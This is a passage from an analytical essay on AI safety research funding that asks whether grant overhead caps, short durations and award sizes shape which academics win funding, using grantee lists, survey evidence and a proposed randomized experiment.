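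The Tübingen award also counts against the prediction about short grants. It lasts two years and pays for five full-time researchers, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). Andriushchenko joined the institute in September 2025 and Abdelnabi in October, a few months before the award. Geiping, who arrived in 2023, already led a large team, which may have made hiring easier for all three.

### Smaller lists and Coefficient Giving's 2025 call

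FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* lists four university researchers, three of whom study attacks on AI systems or defences against them. Two of the four are at University of California campuses. This is weak evidence against the overhead prediction, since the University of California discourages exceptions to its overhead rates, but FAR.AI may have paid the researchers in a way that avoided the issue.

The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropies set up in 2023, gives a larger share of its money to organisations outside universities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared over $5 million. Four are universities:

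- Caltech, for detecting biological threats that imitate known proteins
- Morgan State University in Baltimore, for comparing people's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI
- the University of Illinois Urbana–Champaign, for testing the cybersecurity risks of agents that use computers
- the University of Toronto, for studying how AI agents punish each other for breaking rules

The other seven are companies and nonprofits such as Apollo Research and SecureBio. Many of them already employ people to run evaluations, which helps when a funder wants results quickly. But they also specialise in the areas the fund had asked for, which were biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation and synthetic content.

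Coefficient Giving's 2025 call was large and open to academics at every career stage, so it would be the best test of the predictions about overhead and short grants, but there appears to be no public list of its winners. The funder's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to *Coefficient Giving*, a notice for people who want to train as grantmakers there.

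A few individual grants are public, though they may not have come from the call. The University of Texas at Austin received $885,000 for AI safety research. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 over two years for work on stopping teams of AI agents from taking unsafe actions. The two professors will work with their PhD students and a postdoc, and short grants should favour established groups like this. The two grants total about $1.3 million, or 3% of what Open Philanthropy expected to spend on the call, so they are weak evidence about the other winners.

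Grants to individuals fit their prediction best. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund estimated that most of its grantees were graduate students, postdocs or new professors. But the fund partly intended this, because it wanted to support people early in their careers. It would probably have had many young grantees even if universities had made personal grants easy for professors to use.

### What academics say about grant terms

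The best survey evidence covers professors in all fields, not just AI safety. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham surveyed professors at about 150 major American research universities. They asked each professor how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their research. They also separately measured how much money professors would give up for more time.

They assumed that the value of a grant depends on its amount *A* and its duration *D* in this way:

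value ∝ *A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ)

The estimate of γ was about 0.8, which means the average professor values a 1% increase in a grant's size nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in its length. On average, professors would give up about $50,000 for an extra year.

For a grant like Waterloo's, the formula implies that a typical professor would give up about $40,000 of the $412,500 to have three years instead of two. That would leave $373,000, which is more than the median grant of $300,000 over three years at the universities surveyed. A two-year safety grant of Waterloo's size should therefore appeal to most professors, even if they would like it to last longer.

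Myers and Tham found that professors with easy access to other funding cared less about a grant's length. A new professor with no other grants should care more, which supports the prediction that short grants favour established laboratories. Researchers who needed expensive equipment cared relatively more about money, so a machine learning group with large computing bills may readily accept a short grant.

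The survey also found that a grant's design has only a small effect on how professors work. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% shifted the probability that a professor would choose a given strategy, such as taking more risks, by one or two percentage points. The researchers concluded that design probably has more effect on who seeks the money. They did not ask about overhead, and they surveyed only professors, although students and postdocs bear much of the risk when a short grant ends.

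There are few first-hand accounts from AI safety, and no academic seems to have published one about declining a safety grant because of its overhead cap or length. The closest evidence comes from prospective applicants to the Alignment Project, who asked anonymously whether they could start later or whether to budget for postdocs at all. Their questions show that the terms affected their plans, but they were still considering applying, and AISI then relaxed some of the terms.

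Other accounts describe delays or workarounds. In 2022 someone preparing a proposal at UC Berkeley publicly asked the FTX Future Fund for its full name, address and charitable status in the Bahamas, because the university's research administrators needed them. Ozzie Gooen used BERI to pay contractors when he thought a university could not. Korbinian Kettnaker left his PhD over funding problems caused by FTX's collapse, not because he objected to the terms of his grant.

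Dragan left academic research for industry after eight years as a professor at Berkeley. She said she left because AI capabilities had grown, which she thought made it time to work on alignment inside a company. Better grant terms might not have kept her, and others who leave might care more about an academic salary or a university's computing budget than about overhead.

Few academics have said they were deterred from taking safety funding, but this is only weak evidence that deterrence is rare. A professor who turns down a funder may want money from it later, so has little reason to complain in public. Universities, however, like to announce the grants they win.

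### Other explanations for the pattern

Much of the pattern could come from the topics that funders choose. NSF asked for mathematical guarantees and got many projects in control and robotics. The AI Safety Fund asked for work on biosecurity and cybersecurity and funded projects in those areas. Fields also differed between two programmes at the AI Security Institute. Its programme on risks to wider society supported research on synthetic data for self-driving cars, privacy in images and AI agents in telecommunications, while its Alignment Project supported mathematical and economic research.

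Personal networks matter too. FAR.AI considers only researchers whom experts nominate, and the AI Safety Fund solicited its first grantees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. People who know the field are also more likely to hear about funding and to describe their work in terms a funder recognises. Two of Dragan's former students became professors, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton. Open Philanthropy funded Hadfield-Menell in 2022, and BERI has recruited for Fernández Fisac.

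The field is so small that strong applicants will often have connections to funders. Bengio, for example, founded LawZero and is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board. This does not show that the connection helped, since AISI gave the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board.

A lack of connections to funders could also deter academics, and a higher overhead rate would not solve that problem. One PhD student's adviser wanted to work on AI safety but lacked the money. The student had the impression that grants were much easier to get for insiders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and is influential among the field's funders. The adviser's only connection to the movement was the student.

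University outreach can widen the pool of applicants. UC Santa Cruz gave separate contacts for staff in social sciences and the arts when it circulated Coefficient Giving's 2026 call. A university whose foundation office sends such notices will probably produce more applicants than one with the same overhead policy whose office does not.

Award size has an effect separate from grant length. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Eugene Vinitsky $150,974 for research on how AI agents can adapt to new teammates. If overhead took the permitted 10% of direct costs, about $137,000 would remain, enough to pay a postdoc $90,000 a year for a year and a half. The Alignment Project's grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute. A large grant can justify hiring a team, while a small one is mostly useful to someone who already has one. A list that mixes large and small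 grants could therefore make an effect of small awards look like an effect of short ones.

### The missing applicants

A complete list of winners would not show whether academics at universities that resist low overhead applied less often or were rejected more often. Suppose 1,000 suitable academics work at universities that accept low overhead, and another 1,000 at universities that resist it. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second apply, and the funder accepts one application in ten from each, it funds 20 people from the first group and 10 from the second. It funds the same numbers if 20% of both groups apply and it accepts one application in ten from the first group but only one in twenty from the second. The lists of winners are identical, although the overhead policy deterred 100 applicants in the first case and none in the second.

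The lists are also incomplete. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees, who received a total of $1.41 million, asked it not to publish reports on their grants. One manager suspected that some did not want to be publicly associated with effective altruism because of a small grant. Early-career researchers, who have the most reason to worry about this, may therefore be underrepresented in the public record.

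Coefficient Giving probably has better evidence about deterrence in its own files. Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as "partly an experiment to inform us about the demand" for safety funding, and encouraged people to submit an expression of interest even if they were unsure they would accept a grant. Its records should therefore include academics who showed interest and then withdrew, or who turned down an offer. Counts of these people by university and career stage, with their reasons, would be much more informative than another list of winners.

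A funder could also test directly whether its overhead cap keeps good researchers away. Before the application deadline, it could announce that it would pay 20% overhead at randomly chosen universities and 10% at the others, then compare the applications from the two groups. If 50 grants, each with $500,000 in direct costs, were split equally between the two groups, the higher rate would cost an extra $1.25 million, a modest amount for a funder that spends $150 million a year.
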